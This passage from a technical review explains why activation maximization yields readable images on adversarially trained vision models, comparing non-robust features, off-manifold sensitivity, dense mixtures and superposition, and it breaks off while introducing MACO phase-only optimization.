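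This result most closely matches the prediction that images optimized for robust models should be cleaner, because the robust and standard models were both ResNet-50s and the same search was used for both. But the prediction was about high-frequency energy, and Engstrom and colleagues judged the images by eye without reporting spectra. A legible image could still contain more high-frequency energy than a photograph. Measuring the spectra would be fairly easy because Engstrom and colleagues released their models and code.

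### Generating images of a chosen class

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) did the same for whole classes. They minimized the classification loss for a chosen class $y$:

$$x=\arg\min_{\lVert x'-x_0\rVert_2\le 40}L(x',y),\qquad x_0\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_y,\Sigma_y).$$

The model was again a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, and the search took 60 steps of size 1. It produced varied, recognizable images without an image generator or a penalty on noise.

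However, the starting images gave the search some help. Santurkar and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the photographs in the class, after shrinking those photographs by a factor of four. The mean and covariance together determine the average power at each frequency, so the starting images already had roughly the natural-image spectrum at low frequencies. They also contained blurry patches of the right colours. The experiments by Engstrom and colleagues that start from noise are better evidence that the broad shapes come from the robust model.

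Santurkar and colleagues measured quality in two ways. The Inception Score uses a standard classifier, Inception, and is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big)\Big).$$

The Inception Score is high when the Inception classifier assigns a high probability to one class for each image and its predictions vary across images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of Inception's activations on generated images with those on photographs, and a lower FID is better.

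On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 331.9 for the training photographs. But their FID was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that the images are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer between models, so Inception classifies them very confidently. The images contain strong evidence for a class but lack the statistics of photographs. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier's images had an Inception Score of 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22.

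The gradients of a robust model can also add fine detail. Santurkar and colleagues used them to enlarge photographs shrunk by a factor of eight and got sharper results than ordinary interpolation, especially on the parts that identify the class. The measured error barely improved, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 instead of 21.30. Still, the clean look of images optimized on robust models does not come simply from leaving out high frequencies.

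Robust models also don't always use the features people expect. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget. It seemed to associate horses with blue sky, which is a robust feature that people can see but still a shortcut, so raising its "horse" score did not turn a zebra into a plausible horse.

Robust gradients seem to matter less when something else already keeps the image natural. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and a classifier's gradient can steer them towards a class. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, replaced the standard classifier with an adversarially trained one. When they used each classifier alone to push photographs towards other classes, the robust one produced less noise and clearer features of the target class.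 With the diffusion model, the robust classifier improved the FID only from 2.97 to 2.85, although people who compared pairs of images clearly preferred those made with it.

### How much robustness is needed

Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget seems to be enough for readable gradients. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports them in models trained with low budgets, which were not very robust but had accuracy comparable to standard models on ordinary photographs. Larger budgets may add little, since Santurkar and colleagues got almost exactly the same results on CIFAR-10 when they doubled the budget from 0.5 to 1.0.

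Very large perturbation budgets make a model's gradients worse. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares a model's input gradients with independent estimates of the score, the direction that makes an image more probable under the distribution of natural images. The similarity rose gradually with robustness for three ways of making a model robust. But on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, excessively robust models lost both accuracy and similarity. This makes sense because a large enough perturbation can remove the visible differences between classes. Tsipras and colleagues note that nobody could train a model against their search budget of 40, since a perturbation that large can change what the image shows.

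The budget also affects how much a robust model has in common with standard ones. Springer and colleagues repeated their targeted attacks with ResNet50s trained at small $\ell_2$ budgets as the source models. The table shows how often the attacks also succeeded on standard networks:

| Source model's training budget | DenseNet121 | ResNet50V2 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 77.9% | 15.3% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
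| 0.1 | 84.0% | 64.5% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 67.0% | 59.5% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

An adversarial training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over an image, changes each value by less than a tenth of 1/255. Yet training the source model with this budget made attacks on a ViT more than eight times as successful. Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust networks use features that overlap with those of every standard network they tested. As the budget rises further, attacks on standard convolutional networks become less successful. The researchers suggest that a more robust source model does not use many of the non-robust features that standard networks use.

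When the goal is to understand a standard model, the best substitute may therefore be a robust model trained with the smallest budget that still gives readable images. The robust ResNet-50s of Engstrom and Santurkar had a budget of 3, well beyond the point where this overlap starts to fall.

### Vision transformers, ConvNeXt and CLIP

The hypothesis is mainly about large modern models, where the evidence is less direct. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* compares standard DeiT-S and XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains convolutions, with versions adversarially trained at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. In the last block of the standard DeiT-S, the CLS token's attention maps over the patches were sparse and looked similar across heads. In the robust version, the attention was on the object, and different heads attended to different parts of it.

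The keys of XCiT-S changed too. In the paper's plots of the size of each patch's key in the last block, the standard model had strong activations at random positions and the robust model did not. This difference is interesting because keys were among the units for which Ghiasi and colleagues got only high-frequency patterns. But a cleaner map on a photograph does not guarantee a readable optimized image, and XCiT computes attention differently from an ordinary ViT.

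Adversarial training also weakened the effect of the patch grid. Unlike the standard DeiT-S, the robust one was not especially sensitive to attacks that exactly cover one patch. Cleaner images from a robust ViT might therefore be partly due to a weaker grid pattern, as well as to the loss of non-robust features.

The nearest thing to activation maximization on a robust ViT comes from CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder $f_I$ and a text encoder $f_T$, which turn images and captions into vectors that can be compared. Searching for an image that matches a text $t$ means maximizing

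$$a(x)=\cos\big(f_I(x),f_T(t)\big),$$

so the unit is a direction in CLIP's activation space. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, fine-tuned the image encoder of a CLIP ViT-B/32 on perturbed images, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5, half that of the robust ResNet-50s. The perturbations lowered the similarity between each image and its caption, and training raised it again. The text encoder stayed fixed.

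Before fine-tuning, the gradients on photographs had no visible connection to the text and showed a strong block pattern, which Ganz and Elad attribute to the ViT's patches. Averaging the same model over random noise reduced the blocks and made the gradients somewhat more meaningful. Adversarial fine-tuning gave the clearest gradients.

Ganz and Elad then tried both encoders in CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts a set of curves so that the drawing gets a high CLIP score for matching a text. Without augmentations, the robust encoder produced drawings that fitted the text, while standard CLIP produced nothing meaningful. Augmentations helped standard CLIP, but the robust encoder's drawings were still better. They also generated images from text by optimizing pixels directly, without a generator.

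In the CLIPDraw test, the drawings that standard CLIP made without augmentations also transferred poorly to two other image-text models. A ConvNeXt matched only 2 percent of them to the right text, and a ViT-H/14 matched only 1 percent. If the drawings were full of non-robust features that many models share, these rates should have been higher. But this is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the curves can't draw the finest patterns and the models differ in architecture.

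The robust ViT also needed more help than the robust ResNet-50. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) notes that this pixel optimization still relies on augmentations, and infers that gradients from a single view of the image are not informative enough for realistic results. A realistic picture of a whole caption is harder to produce than a recognizable picture of one unit, and the smaller budget may also matter. Still, robustness alone does not seem to have been enough for this ViT.

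Most claims that robust models see more like people do rest on visualizations, as the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) warned, and testing them properly would require human subjects. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) provides some of this evidence using NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgments about which of two images is more similar to a third. A standard CLIP ViT-B/16 agreed with people 85.1 percent of the time, and two adversarially fine-tuned versions 90.6 and 91.9 percent. For a CLIP ConvNeXt-B, agreement rose from 87.2 to 90.6 and 92.3 percent. For DINO, a ViT trained without labels, it rose only from 90.2 to 90.9 percent.

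These results concern whole embeddings, and a model can measure similarity well even if its individual units respond to mixtures of concepts. The counterpart of Engstrom's experiments would be images optimized for the inner units of robust ViTs, but these are harder to find. It would be especially useful to repeat the spectral measurement of Fel and colleagues on a standard and a robust version of the same ViT.

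### Accuracy and other side effects

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary photographs. The table gives ImageNet accuracy with and without an attack. The first two rows come from Engstrom and colleagues, who attacked with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. The other rows come from *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, which used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and 1,000 photographs.

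| Model | Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 57.90% | 35.16% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 68.2% | 36.7% |
| DeiT-S | Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 66.4% | 35.6% |
| XCiT-S | Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 72.8% | 41.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 70.7% | 46.2% |

Santurkar and colleagues report only 45 percent accuracy for their ImageNet model, although they list the same training settings as Engstrom and colleagues do for the model with 57.90 percent. Adversarial training reduces accuracy less on easier tasks. On the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet, accuracy fell from 98.01 to 92.39 percent.

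The loss of accuracy from adversarial training can be larger for tasks that need detail. Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained networks that label every pixel of an image, and used their gradients to fill in missing regions plausibly. The standard overlap score between predicted and true regions was 60.5 for an ordinary network and 32.2 for the best robust one. Some of this gap probably arises because Sandoval-Segura had to cut training short for lack of computing power.

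Tsipras and colleagues give a simple case in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. It combines one visible feature, which matches the label with probability $p=0.95$, with many weak features. As with the 10,000 measurements in the earlier example, an attacker can reverse all the weak features with small changes.

Consider a classifier that makes errors on a fraction $e$ of ordinary examples. An attacked example usually has a correct visible feature and weak features that point the wrong way. It looks like an ordinary example of the other class whose visible feature happens to be misleading. Such ordinary examples make up only a fraction $1-p$ of the data, so the classifier can misclassify at most $e/(1-p)$ of them. But on an attacked example, the answer that would be an error there is the right one. This leads to the bound

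$$\text{accuracy under attack}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,e=19e.$$

A classifier with 99 percent accuracy on ordinary examples can therefore have at most 19 percent accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the visible feature is 95 percent accurate in both cases. In this example, the robust model is less accurate on ordinary examples because it doesn't use some of the information that the standard model uses.

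The trade-off does not always hold. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits. The robust CLIP encoders became less accurate at classification but better at predicting human similarity judgments.

### What a robust model reveals about a standard one

The robust and standard ResNet-50s have the same strides and max pooling, so these alone cannot explain why only the standard model's optimized images are unreadable. Its weights must either create the noise or fail to suppress it.

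Non-robust features would explain this, but so would other differences in the weights. Adversarial training penalizes sensitivity to any pattern that a small perturbation can exploit, whether or not the pattern predicts a label. So it should also remove bugs in Nakkiran's sense and sensitivity to fine waves that a network never learned to use. If robust models have less superposition, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* argues, that could make their units easier to visualize without any change in frequency.

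A more specific test would be to train a network in the ordinary way on the CIFAR-10 images that Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt with a robust model, then optimize images on it. This training doesn't penalize sensitivity to small perturbations, so if the optimized images were readable, the most likely reason would be the features in the data. If they were still noisy, the penalty used in adversarial training would matter more.

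Even if non-robust features cause the high-frequency patterns, a readable image from a robust model doesn't show what a unit in the standard model detects, because most inner units have no exact counterpart in another network. Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust and standard models learn fundamentally different features. The standard ResNet-50 is also 18 percentage points more accurate on the ImageNet test photographs, so it must be using something that the robust one is not.

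Engstrom and colleagues argue that when the search includes augmentations or a smoothness penalty, it is hard to tell which parts of the image come from the model and which from these additions. A robust model needs neither, so in their view its images show only what the model responds to. This is a good reason to use robust models when researchers can choose which model to study. For a standard model already in use, though, this approach moves the problem from the search to the training, which changes the model under study, while a penalty on the search does not.

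Robust and standard models respond to some of the same features. Inception is a standard network, and its confident predictions on Santurkar's images show that what a robust model adds to an image can also activate a standard one. The Inception Score does not measure whether Inception predicts the intended class, but Springer and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks, which also transferred from robust to standard networks. A researcher could also feed an image optimized on a robust model to a standard model and measure the matching class logit. The difference between this logit and the one produced by the standard model's own unreadable image would indicate how much of the activation the visible features do not account for.

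Fine-tuning can keep the robust model closer to the original. One of the two methods in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* uses no labels and preserves the original embedding. Its encoders generalized better to other tasks than those fine-tuned with labels. But any such method must remove the original model's response to non-robust features, so the resulting images can't show how much those features contributed to a unit's activation.

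## Why adversarial training cleans up the images

Activation maximization produces readable images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and noise from a standard one. Adversarial training changes many things in a network, so this comparison does not show which change makes the images readable. Researchers have proposed four mechanisms: adversarial training may make a model stop using non-robust features, make it less sensitive to changes that lead away from natural images, remove a faint mixture of patterns from each neuron's weights, or reduce superposition. These could all happen at once, but they imply different things about what the noise consists of.

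If adversarial training cleans up the images by removing non-robust features from the model, the noise in a standard model's images consists of patterns that do predict something about photographs. The evidence for this is partial. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt images with a robust model, and a network trained on them in the ordinary way gained some resistance to attacks, but much less than adversarial training provides. Some of the effect could therefore come from the training procedure or from how a network stores what it has learned.

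### Flat responses away from natural images

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all images, most of which look like static. A common simplification treats that part as a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A small change to a photograph $x$ can lead along the surface to another plausible photograph, such as one in which a dog's head has turned slightly, or it can lead off the surface. If $P_x$ projects onto the directions along the surface, the gradient $g=\nabla_x a(x)$ splits into two perpendicular parts, $P_xg$ along the surface and $(I-P_x)g$ off it.

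Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, call a model off-manifold robust if random changes off the surface affect its output much less than random changes in general do. They prove that, for very small changes, such a model is the same thing as one whose gradient lies mostly along the surface. The proof is short. A small change $u$ alters the output by about $g\cdot u$, so for normal noise of equal strength in every direction

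$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot(I-P_x)u)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot u)^2\big]}=\frac{\lVert(I-P_x)g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

The left side is the model's relative sensitivity to changes off the surface, and the right side is the share of the gradient's energy that points off it.

This theorem does not show why adversarial training would produce such a model, and Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous explanation. Their informal argument uses a simpler kind of robust training, which adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert g\rVert^2$ to the loss. Because the two parts of the gradient are perpendicular, the penalty is the sum of a penalty on each. Shrinking the part along the surface raises the classification loss because it makes the classes harder to tell apart, but shrinking the part off the surface does not affect this loss because no training photograph lies there.

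In a linear model, the same penalty works against high frequencies. Suppose the model predicts a label from independent waves, each with strength $s_i$ in photographs and the same correlation $r$ with the label. With squared error and the penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, the best weights are

$$w_i=\frac{r\,s_i}{s_i^2+\lambda}.$$

If a coarse wave that repeats once has strength 1, the natural-image spectrum gives a fine wave that repeats 100 times a strength of 0.01. Without the penalty, the weight on the fine wave is 100 times the weight on the coarse wave, and the fine wave holds 99.99 percent of the gradient's energy. With $\lambda=0.1$, the fine wave's weight is only a ninth of the coarse wave's, and its share of the energy falls to 1.2 percent.

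The example also shows that this mechanism is hard to separate from the loss of non-robust features. Both waves predict the label equally well, so the penalty has suppressed a real non-robust feature. But the penalty would also shrink any weight that random initialization had left on a wave that predicts nothing.

To test their idea on CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the directions along the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. ResNet-18s with little or no robust training were more sensitive to random changes off the surface than along it. With stronger robust training, sensitivity off the surface fell steadily while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. At the strongest settings, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. A gradient penalty, randomized smoothing and adversarial training all produced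 this pattern.

This is good evidence that the different methods have a common effect. However, autoencoders tend to lose fine detail when they compress an image, so many of the changes that this test counts as off the surface may just be high-frequency ones. The result would then be more relevant to noisy optimized images but less informative about natural images in general.

Srinivas and colleagues also try to explain why robust gradients highlight the object in a photograph. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, such as a background, which is independent of the label. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probability of every class, contain only signal. To test the idea, they added a letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distractor. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise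 on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. They point out that when a dataset has many diverse classes, there may be no distractor, because the background also helps to predict the label. This seems to be true of ImageNet.

A larger difficulty is that the theorem describes gradients at photographs, while activation maximization often starts from random noise. Srinivas and colleagues define their ideal classifier on a distribution of noisy images, like the one a diffusion model learns, so that the classifier has a gradient everywhere. In such a distribution, moving a noisy image towards higher probability makes it cleaner. If robust models have similar gradients far from photographs, that would explain why Engstrom and colleagues could start from noise and still get recognizable concepts.

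### Dense mixtures in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, trace the problem to gradient descent itself. They model an image as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary,

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{d}z_jM_j+\xi,$$

where the patterns $M_j$ are perpendicular to each other, $\xi$ is noise, and only about $k$ of the $d$ coefficients $z_j$ are nonzero. The label is the sign of a weighted vote, $\sum_j w^\star_jz_j$. Allen-Zhu and Li then prove what ordinary training does to a two-layer network on such images. Many of the neurons learn one pattern each, but they also pick up a little of all the others. Leaving out constants, the weights of such a neuron are

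$$w_i\approx M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j}w^\star_{j'}M_{j'}.$$

Allen-Zhu and Li use the term "dense mixture" for the sum of all the patterns, each weighted by its contribution to the label. The mixture builds up because each training step moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average, and this sum correlates with the label in that way.

The mixture has little effect on the neuron's input for ordinary images, because they contain only a few of the patterns, but an attacker can add or subtract a small amount of every pattern at once. With $d=10{,}000$, $k=28$ and the missing constants set to one, the mixture changes the neuron's input by about 0.003 on a typical image of norm 1. A perturbation that adds or subtracts a thousandth of every pattern has a norm of only 0.1, but it changes the input by 0.028.

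In this setting, ordinary training leaves the network with almost no accuracy under attack, even with unlimited data. Continuing with adversarial training makes it almost perfectly accurate under attack while changing the weights only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adversarial training mostly cleans a small part of each feature the network already had, rather than adding robust features or removing non-robust ones. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, argue that robust and standard models learn fundamentally different features.

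Allen-Zhu and Li also trained AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, first in the ordinary way and then adversarially. For ResNet-34, accuracy under attack rose from zero to more than 42 percent, while most neurons' weights kept nearly the same direction. In their visualizations of units in the deep layers of a ResNet, adversarial training changed an image of a car mixed with other material into an image of just a car. This is more direct evidence about optimized images than the other theories offer, because it follows the same units through adversarial training. However, adversarial training usually starts from random weights, which makes this unit-by-unit comparison difficult.

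The disagreement with Ilyas and colleagues is smaller than it sounds. The dense mixture correlates with the label, and a small perturbation can reverse that correlation, so it fits their definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Allen-Zhu and Li deny only that the network needs the mixture to classify ordinary images.

Their theory is less able to explain images that are completely unreadable. With the numbers above, the mixture holds only about 7 percent of the energy in a neuron's weights, so gradient ascent on that neuron should return the pattern $M_j$ with faint noise. The share rises to about half if $k$ is close to 100, the largest value the theorem allows for this $d$. Mixtures might also accumulate over the layers of a deep network, but the theorem covers only two layers.

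### Superposition and interference

Dense mixtures can form even when a network has plenty of room, since Allen-Zhu and Li assume perpendicular patterns and more neurons than patterns. Superposition produces a similar effect through crowding. A layer with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, so if it represents $n>m$ features, some of their directions must overlap. Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and $a_i$ the feature's strength in an image. The layer's activation is $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$, and reading out feature $j$ gives

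$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It is usually small if each photograph contains only a few of the features, and the network can suppress small values with a negative bias followed by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

Suppose a layer represents 100 features in 20 dimensions and spreads their directions evenly. The squared overlaps of one feature with all 100, including itself, then add up to $n/m=100/20=5$. The feature's overlap with itself is 1, so its squared overlaps with the other 99 add up to 4, and a typical overlap is about 0.2. If an attacker changes each of the other 99 features by just 0.1, in whichever direction raises the first feature's readout, that readout rises by about 2, twice what the feature itself would add at full strength.

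Gradient ascent does the same thing. The gradient of the readout with respect to the strengths $a_i$ is the list of overlaps, so unrelated features account for a share of

$$1-\frac{m}{n}=1-\frac{20}{100}=80\%$$

of its energy. If the layer represented only 40 features, the share would be 50 percent, and with 20 features it could be zero. This resembles the earlier example of a linear unit with 10,000 weak inputs, except that here the weak inputs need not have anything to do with what the unit detects.

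If the unit detects dogs' ears, the search adds traces of patterns whose directions overlap positively with the direction for ears, perhaps brickwork, wheel spokes or foliage, and subtracts patterns whose overlap is negative. Each trace is too weak to recognize, and the traces have nothing in common except their overlap with the direction for ears, so together they look like noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains the noisy look of adversarial perturbations in this way.

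This explains why the noise lacks structure but not why it is high-frequency. If each trace had the spectrum of a photograph, the sum of many independent traces would have that spectrum too, and would look more like clouds than fine static. The input patterns that excite the features must therefore already contain more fine detail than photographs do. That extra detail would need another cause, such as the large weights on weak waves that a gradient penalty removes.

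### Experiments on toy models and ResNet18

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied a small network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

Without superposition, the row of $W^\top W$ for the first feature is $(1,0,0,\dots)$. With superposition it looks like $(1,\epsilon,-\epsilon,\epsilon,\dots)$, and each $\epsilon$ lets an attacker change the first feature by perturbing another one. Elhage and colleagues controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active, because the network represents more features when they are rarely active together. They then attacked the network with perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input norm. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per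 dimension.

Elhage and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition, but eliminating it took perturbations with 80 percent of the input's norm, far larger than those used on images. They noted that superposition could explain why robust models are less accurate and easier to interpret, but hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

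Gorton and Lewis extended this work with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data with different levels of sparsity, and then trained new ones on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs. At a given sparsity, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In a detailed comparison of two networks, the mean interference between different features was about twice as high in the standard network as in the robust one. An attack on the standard network activated many interfering features at once, while the robust network's activations stayed sparse.

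Even in these toy models, the amount of superposition did not fully explain how vulnerable a network was to attacks. Vulnerability dropped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the robust networks often withstood attacks better than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

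Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image model, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders instead of counting features directly. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to reconstruct each activation vector from a few of them. Reconstruction should be harder when a layer crowds more features together. They trained autoencoders on four stages of ImageNet ResNet18s with $\ell_2$ training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active dictionary entries. For the same number of active entries, the more robust models consistently had lower reconstruction error.

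Gorton and Lewis could not think of any cause for the lower reconstruction error except reduced superposition, but the other mechanisms suggest two. If robust models drop non-robust features, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* argues, the autoencoder has fewer features to reconstruct. Removing dense mixtures could also lower the error by making activations sparser. In both cases the lower error would be a side effect of whatever cleaned up the images.

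Attacks also activated more dictionary entries. In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary photographs activated 126 entries on average, and photographs attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. A weaker, one-step attack activated 128. The increase fits the idea that attacks work through many features at once, though any unusual image might have a similar effect. Running the same count on optimized images, with random noise for comparison, could easily test whether optimized images also contain traces of many features.

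The main limitation is that researchers cannot directly change superposition in a real model. Gorton and Lewis found that the signs of superposition decreased when they made a ResNet18 more robust, but they could not test whether reducing superposition would make the model more robust. They therefore do not claim that superposition is the only cause of adversarial examples, and they cannot say how much it contributes.

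### Interference in vision transformers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to controlling superposition in image models by narrowing one layer. They began with a simple linear network that squeezes the evidence for $k$ classes through $m$ dimensions. Writing $w_c$ for the direction that the network reads as evidence for class $c$, they proved that the best small perturbation for raising class $t$ relative to class $s$ is proportional to

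$$W_e^\top(w_t-w_s),$$

where $W_e$ maps the input into the narrow layer. Attacks by projected gradient descent matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. With two dimensions and $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 0.2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 percent for two classes to 11.1 percent for eight.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained 12-layer ViTs on small photographs, with a narrow layer just before the classifier. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The researchers tested whether the overlaps $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$ predict such side effects on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. Strong weight decay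 had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As it reduced the number of dimensions the ViT effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations are weaker evidence for superposition as a cause than they appear. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the narrow layer with respect to the pixels. A perturbation along the gradient of $z_t-z_s$, the difference between the two logits, is proportional to $J^\top(w_t-w_s)$, and it changes the logit of class $c$ in proportion to

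$$w_c^\top JJ^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

If $JJ^\top$ is roughly a multiple of the identity matrix, this is the overlap that Stevinson and colleagues used as their predictor. The side effects would then follow the overlaps even if the attack changed real non-robust features in the photograph.

Accuracy under attack is a better test, and it gives little support to the idea that superposition in this layer is the main cause of vulnerability. As the narrow layer of the CIFAR-10 ViT grew from two dimensions to ten, accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 57.6 to 89.1 percent, but accuracy under attack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. Stevinson and colleagues take this as a sign that vulnerability does not come from a general lack of capacity. But widening the layer also removed most of the interference between classes, and the ViT remained almost as vulnerable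 as before. Features may still interfere in the earlier layers, which the experiment did not control.

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. They leave the effect of adversarial training on the arrangement of features to future work. There is some evidence that interference shapes attacks on ViTs, but they have not shown that reducing interference would make a ViT's optimized images readable.

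### Predictive patterns or by-products

The mechanisms differ most clearly in what they imply about the noise, and each suggests an experiment whose result would be less expected under the others.

| Mechanism | What the noise consists of | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Faint patterns that predict a class or another property of photographs | A new network can learn the class from the noise alone |
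| Off-manifold sensitivity | Patterns that training photographs hardly contain, whether or not they predict anything | Copies of a network trained from different random weights produce unrelated noise |
| Dense mixtures | Traces of all the patterns that vote for a class | Many neurons in a layer have the same noise |
| Superposition | Traces of other features that share the unit's dimensions | A wider layer gives cleaner images without adversarial training |

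Ilyas and colleagues trained a working classifier on unrecognizable images built from noise, which is some evidence that the noise is predictive. Leftover sensitivity to meaningless patterns could not produce this result by itself. For the related experiment with wrong labels, Gorton and Lewis suggest an explanation based on superposition, in which attacks contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right. But if those features were unrelated to the class, a network that learned to associate brickwork, for example, with dogs should do badly on real photographs of dogs.

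The toy models suggest a way around this problem. Elhage and colleagues found that a network tends to represent features that occur together in perpendicular directions, or in similar directions when it has too few dimensions. It tends to represent features that never occur together in opposite directions. Gradient ascent on "dog" would then add traces of things that often appear with dogs and subtract traces of things that do not. This noise would result from the shortage of dimensions, but it would still help to predict the class. A new network could therefore learn from the noise even if superposition caused it.

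Comparing separately trained networks has a similar problem. Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixtures depend on the data rather than on the random starting weights, so they should transfer between networks, as non-robust features should. Interference transfers only if the networks arrange their features alike. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, between 5 and 98 percent of attacks transferred, depending on how strongly correlations in the data fixed that arrangement. Their small ViTs, trained from scratch, arranged the classes consistently. When they instead fine-tuned a ViT pretrained on millions of ImageNet photographs, the classes were about equally far apart and their order changed with each run. Noise that fails to transfer between large pretrained models could come from superposition or from leftover sensitivity, but it would count against non-robust features and dense mixtures.

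Optimizing images on ViTs that differ only in the width of their feed-forward layers would better separate the effect of superposition from other causes. If wider layers gave clearer content but the excess high frequencies remained, superposition would explain the jumbled images, and the high frequencies would have a separate cause.

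## Fixing the Fourier magnitude and optimizing only the phase

Adversarial training makes optimized images readable by changing the model, whereas magnitude constrained optimization (MACO), which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, restricts which images the optimizer can produce. These images all have the Fourier magnitudes of an average photograph, so they cannot contain the excess high-frequency energy that Fel and colleagues had measured in images optimized for a ViT. MACO is therefore a fairly direct test of the prediction that limiting high frequencies produces legible images on a standard model, with somewhat lower activation.

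### The algorithm

The program first averages the magnitude of each wave over a large set of photographs, here ImageNet:

$$r(u,v)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big|\mathcal{F}(x)(u,v)\big|.$$

It does this once and reuses the result for every unit and every model. The search then looks for the phases that most excite the unit, averaged over random augmentations $\tau$:

$$\varphi^\star=\arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big],\qquad x^\star=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi^\star}).$$

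One step goes as follows:

1. Combine the fixed magnitudes with the current phases and apply the inverse transform to get an image.
2. Add uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to every pixel.
3. Cut out a random crop, on average 25 percent of the image, and resize it to fit the network.
4. Run the network on the crop and compute the gradient of the unit's response with respect to the phases.
5. Update the phases with NAdam, a variant of the Adam optimizer, at a learning rate of 1.0.

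Fel and colleagues repeat this 256 times. MACO adjusts only the phase of each wave, whereas the Fourier parametrization adjusts the real and imaginary parts of its coefficient. MACO also needs no low-frequency weights $w$ or smoothness penalty.

A linear unit shows what the search does to a single wave. Suppose the unit's weights have the Fourier transform $G=|G|e^{i\psi}$. By Parseval's theorem, its response is

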